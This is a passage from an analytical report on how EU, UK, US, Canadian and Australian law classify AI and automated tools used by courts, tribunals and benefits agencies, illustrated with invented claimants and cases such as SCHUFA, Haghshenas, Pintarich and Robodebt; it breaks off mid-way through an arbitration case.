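The transcription example shows that the Commission gives more weight to the half of recital 61 about a tool's purpose than to the half about its effect on a case. The Commission acknowledges that a transcript may become evidence and that mistakes in it may affect fundamental rights, but it still puts the tool outside the high-risk category because the tool is intended only to record. This holds even if a judge can search the transcript for the place where a witness discussed a topic. The classification could change if the tool also summarised the transcript or selected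 the key arguments. The Commission treats software that assigns cases by workload similarly, although who hears a case can affect its result. That classification might change if the program also assessed whether a single judge or a panel should hear the case, or whether the court had jurisdiction.

For legal research, a tool's classification depends on how it finds its results. A search by keywords or by area of law counts as retrieval and is exempt, however sophisticated the search engine. A tool that analyses the facts of K's case, selects the relevant precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk. The distinction makes sense because a judge who types "delayed flight" into a database has already decided that the delay is the issue, whereas the second tool makes that choice for them. But the exempt search engines can accept questions in ordinary language and summarise what they find.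 If a judge described K's situation in three sentences in the search box, it would be hard to say whether the tool was searching for keywords or analysing facts.

Drafting judgments is the clearest example of a high-risk use. A tool that analyses the facts and submissions, identifies the law and generates reasons is high-risk, and so is one that fills in templates for small claims or undisputed debts. The drafting tools that Spain's justice authorities are developing would presumably be high-risk too. Their providers would then have to meet the high-risk requirements as well as the Spanish council's conditions, but the classification does not make the tools unlawful.

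One additional function can move a sorting tool across the line. The Commission describes a program that reads an incoming claim and classifies it, for example as a contract or inheritance case. Reading a claim is arguably interpreting facts, so the program is in the category, but exceptions (a) and (d) both apply. If the program also recommends whether the court should admit the case, neither exception applies unless it makes only technical checks. Review by court staff does not change this. The recommendation requires a substantive assessment, and it comes very close to the final decision because a claim that the court finds inadmissible goes no further. If K had filed her appeal two days late, counting the days would be a technical check, but recommending that the tribunal reject her excuse would not.

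The Commission's example of a tool for repetitive cases shows why a provider can't classify each function separately. A court might use such a tool for hundreds of compensation claims from passengers on the same cancelled flight. The tool extracts the facts of each claim, groups similar claims, and searches earlier decisions for comparable cases and patterns of reasoning. It then suggests passages for the final decision based on how those cases ended. On its own, the grouping function would be preparatory and could qualify for an exemption. But in this tool, the group determines which earlier decisions come up, and those decisions determine the suggested text. If the tool groups a passenger who refused a replacement flight with passengers who were never offered one, the mistake can end up in the judgment even though the search and drafting functions worked as designed. The Commission therefore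 judges the tool by its combined functions and classifies it as high-risk.

This rule also prevents a vendor from selling a high-risk system as several harmless modules, and the Commission extends it to AI agents that act together. Its effect is less clear when a court buys the parts separately. A procedural tool linked to a high-risk system keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not "structure or feed" outputs that materially influence the case. A transcript sent automatically to a drafting program feeds the draft in any ordinary sense, so the link could make the transcription tool part of a high-risk system. If a clerk copies the transcript over instead, there may be no combined system to classify, even though the judge receives the same draft.

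The exempted tool most useful to K is the program that checks a finished draft. It compares the draft with the case file, so it could flag that the draft never deals with page 31, whereas the consistency check that Birss uses can only find conflicts within a judgment. The Commission exempts the program as long as it does not assess credibility, determine what happened or suggest how the judge should answer the question it raises. There is some tension with the Commission's general statement that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or legal position, since a reminder about the hospital would be most valuable if it changed the result. The natural reply is that the judge makes that change and the program only raises the question. That's sensible, but providers of more intrusive tools could make a similar argument.

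### Is a chronology free of evaluation?

The chronology is the weakest of the examples. The Commission describes a tool that reconstructs timelines of events from different pieces of evidence and cites the sources. In its view, the tool organises factual material "without analysing, evaluating or drawing conclusions". That fairly describes an index of every dated passage in the file, but it is much less convincing as a description of the readable timeline a busy judge would want.

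One problem is conflicting evidence. Suppose a police document gives 3 March as the date of K's release, while K said in her interview that it was around the tenth. A tool that lists both dates with their sources has organised the evidence, but one that prints only 3 March has resolved the conflict in favour of the document, and has also made her stay at home after her release look about a week longer. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission treats resolving an ambiguity in the sources as a sign that a tool has gone beyond retrieval.

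Relevance is the other problem, even when nobody disputes a date. A timeline has to leave out most of the events in a 50-page transcript. A program could reasonably omit the father's time in hospital from a chronology of K's detentions and flight, because it didn't happen to her. But omitting it amounts to judging that it matters less. For visa files, the Commission refuses exception (a) to a tool that hides documents or labels them "less useful", and a short chronology can have the same effect without any label.

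A provider that relies on the filter to exempt a tool from the high-risk category must document its reasons before releasing the tool and register it in an EU database. The documentation must describe the tool's purpose, explain why it would otherwise be high-risk, identify the exception and show that there is no profiling. A provider whose tool is outside the category altogether has none of these duties. As the draft stands, a prose summary of K's interview that selects the key points may well be high-risk for a court, while a chronology drawn from the same pages is outside the category, even though both can omit the hospital. Chronology tools would fit better among the exempt tools, or outside the category only if they list conflicting dates and link to everything they leave out.

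### When use drifts

Classification depends on a tool's intended purpose. The provider defines that purpose and assesses the tool before releasing it, and the Commission states that the circumstances in which a judicial authority uses the tool are "not decisive". The Act also takes account of the provider's instructions and sales material, so a company can't advertise a program as a way to draft judgments and then rule out drafting in the manual. Authorities can investigate a classification, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a tool to avoid the high-risk rules.

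People may still use a tool for something its provider never intended. A court might install a general-purpose assistant for emails and meeting notes, and a judge might then paste in an appeal and ask for reasons dismissing it. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer (an organisation that uses someone else's AI system) takes on the provider's obligations under the Act if it repurposes the system for a high-risk use. In principle, then, the court would have the duties that the software company avoided.

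That rule works best when the change of use is official. If a court administration decides that all its judges should draft with the assistant, it has plainly given the system a new purpose, and it can plan for the duties that follow. If one judge does so once, it isn't obvious that the system has a new purpose, and the administration may never learn of it. A court would also struggle to document a model it did not build. The Act requires the original provider to cooperate, unless the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, made failure to cooperate punishable by fines.

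Drift can also occur without a new purpose. A judge who at first uses the chronology to find passages in the transcript may, after a few months, read only the chronology. The tool still does what its provider intended, so its classification stays the same even though it now influences the decision much more. Unlike the Act's classification test, the English rule that judges must always read the underlying documents addresses this situation directly.

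### The case for classifying by purpose

Classifying a tool by its real effect would work worse than the Commission's scheme, although it is easy to construct cases that the scheme handles badly. Nobody could classify a tool until courts had used it, and even then they would have to guess what each judge would otherwise have decided. The same program might be high-risk for a judge who skims but not for one who reads everything. A provider can't design or document a product on that basis, but it does know what it is building the product to do, which is the same in all member states.

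The intended-purpose test also works well for the tools that matter most. A program that writes reasons or recommends a result is high-risk however the judge promises to use it, and splitting it into modules doesn't change that. This makes the Act stricter than many of the court policies described earlier, which often accept a use because a person reviews the output.

Widening the high-risk category would also have a drawback. If it covered every tool that might affect a case, it would include transcription, scheduling and perhaps ordinary search, and courts might keep using slower methods that also produce errors. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Act already overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026)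 that the filter may be narrower than many providers expect.

On balance, purpose seems a reasonable basis for regulating products, as long as nobody takes "not high-risk" to mean "can't affect the decision". In its transcription example, the Commission nearly admits that a tool that isn't high-risk can still affect the decision. Its case is less persuasive for tools that select facts for the judge. Selecting facts is part of their intended purpose, so the Commission could take it into account without studying how judges use the tools.

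### Benefits offices and asylum authorities

Annex III has separate entries for public authorities. Point 5(a) covers tools for evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, and point 7(c) covers tools for examining asylum, visa and residence applications. The same four exceptions and the rule on profiling apply to these entries. Data protection law applies a further test to decisions made by automated means.

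In benefits cases, the Commission would allow a provider to exempt a tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, because the tool does not analyse the particular claim. A tool that examines completed eligibility checks for unusual patterns could qualify under exception (c) if it does not propose outcomes in live cases or evaluate the staff. In a visa office, software may scan and file documents, or flag an incomplete form so that staff can return it, but it may not suggest next steps or assess credibility.

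The asylum examples apply almost exactly to the first stage of a case like K's. The Commission counts transcribing interviews, translating them and producing "neutral summaries for the file" as preparatory tasks. A summary tool loses the exception if it introduces things the applicant didn't say, assesses her credibility or connects her statements to the legal test. K's one-page summary does none of these, even though it leaves out the hospital, so a provider could exempt the tool that wrote it.

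The scope of the exemption depends on what "neutral" means. If it only means that a summary adds nothing and offers no opinion, the exemption conflicts with recital 53, because a summary that leaves out a vital explanation can affect the substance of the decision. If it also means that the summary must be fair and complete on the points that matter, the exemption is narrower and much better, but the provider needs evidence that the tool usually produces such summaries. The Commission should say which meaning it intends. It should also explain why an authority's summary can be preparatory when a court tool that summarises or selects the key arguments may be high-risk, since the official and the judge both have to decide whether to believe the same person.

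### What high-risk status requires, and from when

A high-risk system is lawful, but its provider must make it comply with the Act before releasing it. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) lists risk management, data governance and human oversight among the provider's duties. The Act also requires technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users and an appropriate level of accuracy. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard its output. For a high-risk summary tool, the provider would presumably have to find out how often it leaves out important facts and warn the court. Courts and agencies that use high-risk systems have their own duties, including assigning oversight to competent people.

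These classifications may still change. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission said it would adopt a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, the guidelines still appear to be a draft.

The duties are not yet in force either. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. The legislators said this was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared only in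 October 2026, and the rest were still under development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Raposo thinks Brussels has only given itself more time. The Omnibus kept the registration duty for exempted tools, which the Commission had proposed to abolish, but reduced the information that providers must submit.

Some court tools will have even longer to comply. For a high-risk system already on the market or in use before December 2027, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The cutoff applies to the date when the first unit of a model entered the market or came into use. A drafting tool that one court lawfully adopts in November 2027 could therefore spread unchanged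 to other courts, and produce draft judgments for more than two and a half years, before its provider has to meet the high-risk requirements.

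## When does an agency's use of AI count as making the decision?

The AI Act classifies a tool by its intended purpose, before anyone uses it. Data protection law and many governments' own rules on automation instead depend on how much the tool contributes to decisions about particular people. The wording varies by country. A rule may apply if a decision rests solely on automated processing, if someone draws strongly on a score, if no person takes a meaningful part, if an output is a principal basis for the decision, or if the tool merely assists. The same software can therefore be covered under one wording and not under another.

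R is an invented claimant who receives a housing benefit. Every month her brother sends her money to repay a loan. The benefits agency has a program that reads bank data, gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100 and flags any above 80. It treats the brother's transfers as undeclared income and gives her claim a 91. A caseworker then decides whether to stop her payments. Caseworkers may disagree with the score, but they follow it in 97% of files, and R's caseworker stops her payments.

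### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On a literal reading, the article does not protect R, because a caseworker opened her file and made the decision. On that reading, an agency could avoid the article by putting a person at the end of the process.

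The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) partly closed that route in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a credit-scoring case that lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

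The CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court treated the score itself as the decision. Because SCHUFA's computers produced the score automatically, the second condition was met whether or not someone at the bank later looked at the application. The third condition depended on how much the score affected the applicant, and the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that a score is a decision under Article 22 if the recipient draws strongly on it, giving it a "determining role".

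The judges worried that the law could be circumvented. If scoring were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have to explain a bad score to applicants such as OQ because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

It isn't clear that R's agency meets this standard, even at 97%, because that figure could cover all claims or only the flagged ones. Suppose the program scores 1,000 claims and flags 50. If caseworkers leave the 950 unflagged claims alone and stop payments in 20 of the flagged ones, they have followed the score in 97% of all claims, even though they rejected 30 of the 50 flags. But if they stop payments in 97% of the flagged claims, a claimant with a high score nearly always loses the benefit. The finding in SCHUFA was of this second kind, since it concerned what happened to people with bad scores.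 Suppose that the 97% figure for R's agency also refers to flagged claims.

The judgment doesn't settle whether it matters who produced the score. The CJEU was dealing with three parties, and it referred to that arrangement when it explained the gap in protection. If R's agency buys its scores from a data company, her case closely resembles OQ's. If the agency runs the program itself, it holds all the information R could ask for, so that part of the reasoning no longer applies. But the agency could still avoid Article 22 by calling the decisive step preparatory, and the objection to that seems just as strong when the agency produces the score itself.

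The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how the banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The same score could therefore be a decision in one agency and only information in another, and it could gradually become a decision as caseworkers came to trust it.

If the score does count as a decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and lays down safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law. This is plausible, since the GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as something a law may authorise. According to the CJEU, the safeguards must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision, which would give R a chance to explain the loan.

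She could also ask how the program had treated her data. In a February 2025 ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to them, and that a complex formula is not enough. Breaches can also lead to large fines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber, but Uber is a company, and each EU country decides whether its public authorities can face such fines.

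### What the caseworker has to do

The UK kept the word "solely" but changed its meaning. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the counterpart for law enforcement bodies, contains the same definition and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

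Draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out criteria for meaningful human review. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind its output. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The system's designers don't count as reviewers, because their work ended long before any individual case arose. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part.

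Under this test, much depends on what R's caseworker does. One caseworker might open R's bank records, notice that the same person sends the same sum on the first of every month, and ring R to ask about it. Another might see only the number 91 and a "confirm" button, with forty more files to finish before lunch. The first is meaningfully involved even if they agree with the score, and the second isn't. An agreement rate of 97% is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which kind of review took place, because careful caseworkers would also agree with an excellent fraud detector nearly all the time.

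Because the test applies to each decision separately, the same program could produce automated decisions with one official and human decisions with another. That is probably the right way to think about R's rights, but it makes the test hard to enforce. A regulator would need to know what happened in individual files, and the best evidence would be the agency's own records.

There is some evidence that organisations use human review to escape the rules. According to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026), the ICO looked at automated recruitment and found that many organisations claimed to have human review, which would take them outside the restrictions. But the review was often superficial or inconsistent, and applicants didn't know that automated decisions were part of the process. These were recruiters, not benefits agencies, but an agency with a backlog has much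 the same incentive.

UK law is more permissive than the GDPR about automated decisions. If R's decision does count as automated, the agency may generally still make it, as long as it gives people information about such decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions apply if a decision uses sensitive data, such as health information, so those restrictions would matter more for a disability benefit than for R's.

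The guidance isn't final. The ICO took comments until 29 May 2026, and in mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects the code to carry more weight than guidance because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

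### Tests that apply despite human review

The US federal government's test depends on how the AI's output is used, not on the caseworker. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office (OMB), sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, someone's rights or access to government services. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Biden administration's memorandum M-24-10 already used the phrase "a principal basis" for AI that affects rights.

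The word "a" implies that a decision can have more than one principal basis. R's bank records may be one and her score another. Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding a reviewer doesn't remove the duties.

OMB's list of AI uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact includes detecting fraud in government services, deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, and translating for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision. The European Commission, by contrast, classes the translation of asylum interviews as preparatory.

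The presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis. According to a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in one of the listed areas without meeting the definition. R's agency could therefore argue that caseworkers use its score only to decide where to look, and base their decisions on the bank records. That argument is weak when 97% of flagged claimants lose their payments, though it would be fair if caseworkers investigated each flagged claim from scratch. An official who makes the argument must put it in writing for the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must generally publish a summary.

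If the score is high-impact, the agency must test it before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, it must also offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal. The agency must stop using AI that doesn't comply. But the chief AI officer can waive individual requirements, for instance if one would unacceptably impede critical operations, and small pilots that meet certain conditions are exempt. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so R couldn't sue the agency for breaching it.

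Canada's test is the broadest. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system as any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, updated in June 2025, explains that this includes cases where an officer makes the final decision. Its examples include estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, generating a score about a client and recommending that an officer approve or deny a benefit. R's score would be covered whether caseworkers followed it in 97% of files or in 30%.

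The Government of Canada's directive doesn't cover tools that neither replace nor assist judgment. A program may check that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, calculate a cost from a published formula or apply a clear statutory age limit without coming under the directive. But the directive does cover a summary of client information if an officer uses it to determine eligibility, and it covers sorting applications by complexity on criteria set by a machine. Canada's immigration department is subject to the directive, yet its AI strategy describes triage and summaries as administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. It's difficult to see how both descriptions can be right.

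| Test | What matters | R's score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely" read literally | Whether any person took part | Not covered, because a caseworker decided |
| SCHUFA, "draws strongly" | Whether the score played a determining role | Probably covered, most clearly if an outside body supplied it |
| UK, "meaningful human involvement" | What the caseworker did in R's file | Covered only if the review was a formality |
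| US, "principal basis" | Whether the score was a main ground | Covered, unless the agency can justify an exception |
| Canada, "assists" | Whether the tool helped with a judgment | Covered, whatever the agreement rate |

Suppose the agency hires more caseworkers, and they begin to investigate properly and stop payments in only 60% of flagged claims. SCHUFA would be much harder to apply, and the UK test would no longer cover most of the files. The US test might still cover most of them, since many decisions could still rest mainly on the score, and the result in Canada would not change.

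### Canadian courts and the officer's signature

Canada's courts have given AI assistance far less weight than the country's directive does. In the leading case, *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a visa officer in Ankara wasn't satisfied that the applicant would leave Canada when his or her work permit expired, and so refused to grant one. The applicant argued that the decision came from AI, namely Chinook, software that the immigration department uses to display information from its case files.

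Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that a visa officer had made the decision. According to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*, nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works, and the government hadn't rebutted the applicant's claims about it. The judgment, as quoted there, calls the use of AI "irrelevant" because an officer had made the decision and judicial review is about whether a decision was fair and reasonable.

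The judge's finding was about who made the decision and what had gone into it, and he had very little evidence about the software. Some readers have taken the ruling further than it goes, including BC Injury Law, a legal blog that read it as permission for AI to write a decision that affects someone's rights. The software, Chinook, may not use AI at all. In *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, the immigration department (IRCC) maintained that Chinook uses no AI, contains no decision-making algorithms and does not recommend outcomes. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* suggests it is better to think of Chinook as a decision-support tool.

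The reasoning still matters because it would apply equally to a tool that did much more. If R's case went to a court that followed *Haghshenas*, the agency would point out that a caseworker had stopped her payments, and the 97% would be irrelevant. The court could still set the decision aside as unreasonable, without knowing that a score existed, if R had told the caseworker about the loan and the written reasons ignored it. R would have a harder case if the reasons looked sound. A caseworker can accept a score without question and then write a sensible paragraph about undeclared income, and the court couldn't tell from the paragraph that the reasons were written to fit the score.

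To prove that, R would need evidence from inside the agency, and later cases suggest she would struggle to get it. In *Mehrara v Canada* (2024), which concerned refused study permit and visa applications, the court considered how much applicants are entitled to know about the software. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up the answer as "not much at all". In another ruling, described in Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*, the court dismissed an applicant's concerns about Chinook as speculation because she had no clear evidence that the software had replaced the officer or made the decision unfair. The court cited *Haghshenas* and three other 2023 cases for the view that using Chinook is not a problem in itself.

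It is reasonable for courts to require evidence before quashing a decision, but an applicant who isn't entitled to information about the software can hardly produce evidence of its influence. The GDPR creates a similar problem. R gets an explanation of the logic only if her case falls within Article 22, and to show that it does, she may need to know how caseworkers use the score. SCHUFA helped OQ because the German court had already made a finding about the banks.

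### Does a decision need a human mind?

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax case in the Federal Court of Australia, raised the opposite problem of what happens when a computer produces something that looks like a decision but no official has made one.

Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and he asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An authorised officer typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent out a letter that the officer hadn't read. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, which included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later cancelled only a small part of the interest. Pintarich argued that it had already decided the matter in the letter and couldn't decide it again.

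All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich because, in their view, a decision to cancel the interest required both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly thought he lacked the authority to cancel it, so he had made no decision for the letter to express. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

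Justice Kerr doubted this because agencies now rely so much on automation. He thought the court should ask whether the officer's conduct was part of the agency's normal practice and whether people outside the agency would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could send a letter in its own name and later disown it by explaining what its officer had really been thinking. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static". In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

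The majority's approach fits badly with data protection law. Under Article 22, a person gets extra protection because no human took part, while in *Pintarich* the absence of human thought meant there was no decision to rely on. If R's agency had cleared her by automated letter and demanded the money back six months later, it could say, on the majority's reasoning, that nobody had ever considered her case. Under Kerr's test, the agency would be bound by its letter, at least until it corrected the mistake through a proper process.

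However, the majority described only what a decision generally involves, and accepted that this might not suit every legal issue. Parliament can also legislate for a computer's output to count as an agency's decision, as it has for registering business names. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, argues for a more flexible and modern interpretation of "decision" in the Australian statute on judicial review, so that an agency could not avoid review on the ground that its computer had no mental process.

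### Robodebt and the harmless calculation

Robodebt, also in Australia, is a notorious example of a government treating an important step as arithmetic. Between 2015 and 2019, the country's welfare agency looked for overpayments by taking people's yearly income from tax records and spreading it evenly across 26 fortnights, even though entitlement depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed. Many people had to disprove debts they didn't owe.

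In 2019, the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Robodebt could calculate every sum correctly and still get the debt wrong, because it assumed that averages showed what people had earned. Rules that exempt calculations can miss this kind of error. M-25-21 doesn't cover systems that only follow rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover a scheme like this. Canada's guide would exclude the scheme if it were an automated calculation, but on a careful reading should include it, because the averaging replaced a judgment about someone's earnings and the law had not prescribed that averaging. An official who was sure that the scheme only did arithmetic would probably miss this. Article 22 doesn't depend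 on whether a system is AI, and would apply if a debt notice went out without meaningful review.

A royal commission recommended in 2023 that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025, but no general statute appears to have followed. A smaller reform, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies if they use personal information in computer programs that make significant decisions, or that do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. This wording would cover a score like R's more easily than "solely" does, but the reform would not require an agency to tell R that a program had flagged her.

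### Narrow tests and broad ones

An agency can apply a narrow test without much argument, because anyone can tell whether a person took part in a decision. But the test is so easy to avoid that it can make people worse off. If R's payments had stopped with no caseworker involved, she would have had a right to an explanation and a human review. If a caseworker presses "confirm", her payments stop for the same reason, but she loses those rights under a literal reading of "solely".

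Requiring meaningful involvement addresses that problem but loses the clarity that made the narrow test attractive. The "draws strongly" standard is easier to measure, since an agency can count how often a high score leads to a refusal. That rate is useful evidence of influence, but it would make a poor legal threshold because it would be easy to manipulate. A manager could tell caseworkers to clear every tenth flagged claim, which would lower the rate to 90% without anyone considering the files more carefully.

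Agencies would find it much harder to avoid a broad test by adding a nominal reviewer, but such a test could cover almost any office software, because almost all of it assists someone. Canada's guide includes tools that present information from several sources to an officer, which could describe a fairly ordinary search screen. Each new system within the directive needs an impact assessment, which the department must publish. Officials who have to do this for software they consider harmless will be tempted to describe it as administrative.

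Canada's directive reduces the burden by matching most duties to a system's impact. At the lowest of four levels, it requires no peer review, staff training or notice to clients, and the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. This seems a better way to spare harmless tools from unnecessary duties than excluding every tool that has a human reviewer, because a department must consider what a tool does before treating it as minor.

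The tests also have different consequences, so they aren't quite alternatives to one another. Article 22 is a prohibition that gives individuals rights, and applying it to every search screen would be excessive. The American and Canadian rules mostly govern how agencies manage their own systems, so they can be broader. If R could prove that the narrower European law applied to her, she might reasonably prefer it to an American memorandum that plainly covers her score but that she can't enforce.

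## Where do tribunals and arbitrators draw the line?

In August 2025 Christopher McNall, a judge in the tax chamber of the UK's First-tier Tribunal, ended a routine decision about documents, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), with eight paragraphs on how he had used AI to produce it. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described this as apparently the first published UK judicial decision of its kind. The decision shows where one judge drew the line in a real case, whereas the court policies described earlier state what judges may do in general.

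The eleven appeals concerned capital gains tax and offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake before interest. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the UK tax authority, to hand over documents that might show they had claimed tax relief in time, or that HMRC had treated their claims as valid. McNall used the judiciary's private version of Copilot, "principally" to summarise the documents before him. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did no legal research with AI. He weighed the arguments and decided the terms of the order himself. He also cited *Medpro*, a recent tax case, for the principle that a decision, read fairly, must show the judge's independent judgment.

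McNall thought the application suited AI because it was a separate procedural question that he could decide on paper. The parties had put their whole positions in writing, he heard no evidence, and he didn't have to decide whether anyone was honest. K's asylum appeal would meet almost none of these conditions, since she testifies and the result depends on whether the judge believes her.

### What the summaries could have changed

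Deciding a case on paper makes a summary easier to check but more influential. The judge had only five written submissions and their enclosures to read, so he could compare everything in the summaries with the originals. But he held no hearing, so no barrister could tell him if he had missed the main point.

Some small details mattered to the decision. The taxpayers had eight documents for 2002 that did not appear on HMRC's list, and letters from 2009 and 2011 that seemed to contradict HMRC's case. McNall relied on both when he concluded that HMRC's search had been inadequate, even though HMRC had reviewed nine boxes of papers and disclosed 417 documents. He ordered a further search and required HMRC to disclose even documents that hurt its case, which the tribunal's rules don't normally demand. An accurate summary could have reported that the taxpayers criticised HMRC's search but left out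 the eight documents, and the taxpayers would then have lost some of their best evidence.

The taxpayers also asked for HMRC's internal documents and its correspondence with foreign tax authorities, and McNall refused. One of his reasons was that, on the taxpayers' own case, these documents "may" be significant, and he added "(not 'will')", a distinction that summaries often lose.

Nothing suggests that Copilot misled him. He listed the documents he had considered and quoted from the submissions, so he probably read them with some care. But he didn't explain how he checked the summaries, or say whether he read them before or after the submissions. If he only compared each line of a summary with its source, he could have missed an omission, for the same reason that K's judge could miss the hospital.

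His point about credibility is also slightly oversimplified. Although he didn't have to decide whether a witness was lying, he did have to decide whether to trust HMRC's assurance that it had searched properly. He thought it "inherently implausible" that HMRC had no copies of its own letters, and that assessment depended on facts in the material that Copilot had summarised.

McNall's conditions are still sensible because they limit the damage a bad summary can do and make it realistic to read everything. But the taxpayers' protection came from the reading itself. With 5,000 pages of submissions, the same conditions would have been formally met but would have protected them much less.

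The parties could easily have provided another check, since the taxpayers' lawyers would have needed only a few minutes to notice that their eight documents were missing. In *Use of AI in the Tribunal* (2025), a comment on the case, the barrister Brendan McGurk predicts that litigants will claim a right to see how an AI tool summarised their case and how the judge checked the result.

The ban at Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board seems to rule out what McNall did, even for a procedural order. Such a ban is easier to defend for a refugee tribunal, where so many cases depend on credibility, than for a tax tribunal. The Canada Industrial Relations Board's emphasis on personal responsibility is closer to McNall's approach, since he ended his decision by accepting responsibility for the material in it.

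### The secretary as fourth arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private person decide their dispute, and courts enforce the award with only limited review. The parties often choose an arbitrator for that person's experience, so they have a particular reason to object if someone else does the work.

Arbitrators faced this problem with human assistants long before generative AI. In a large case, the panel may appoint a tribunal secretary, often a younger lawyer, to organise the files and help with drafts. Many lawyers worry that the secretary of a three-person panel will become a "fourth arbitrator".

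England's High Court dealt with that worry in *P v Q & Ors* (2017). The chairman of an arbitration panel meant to email his secretary, "Your reaction to this latest from [Claimant]?", but sent the message to a paralegal at the claimant's law firm. The claimant then examined the panel's time records and found that the secretary had spent 14 hours on deciding whether to pause the arbitration, the chairman 10, and the other two arbitrators 4¾ and 2. The chairman lost his post for an unrelated reason, and the claimant asked the court to remove the other two, arguing that they had let the secretary do their job.

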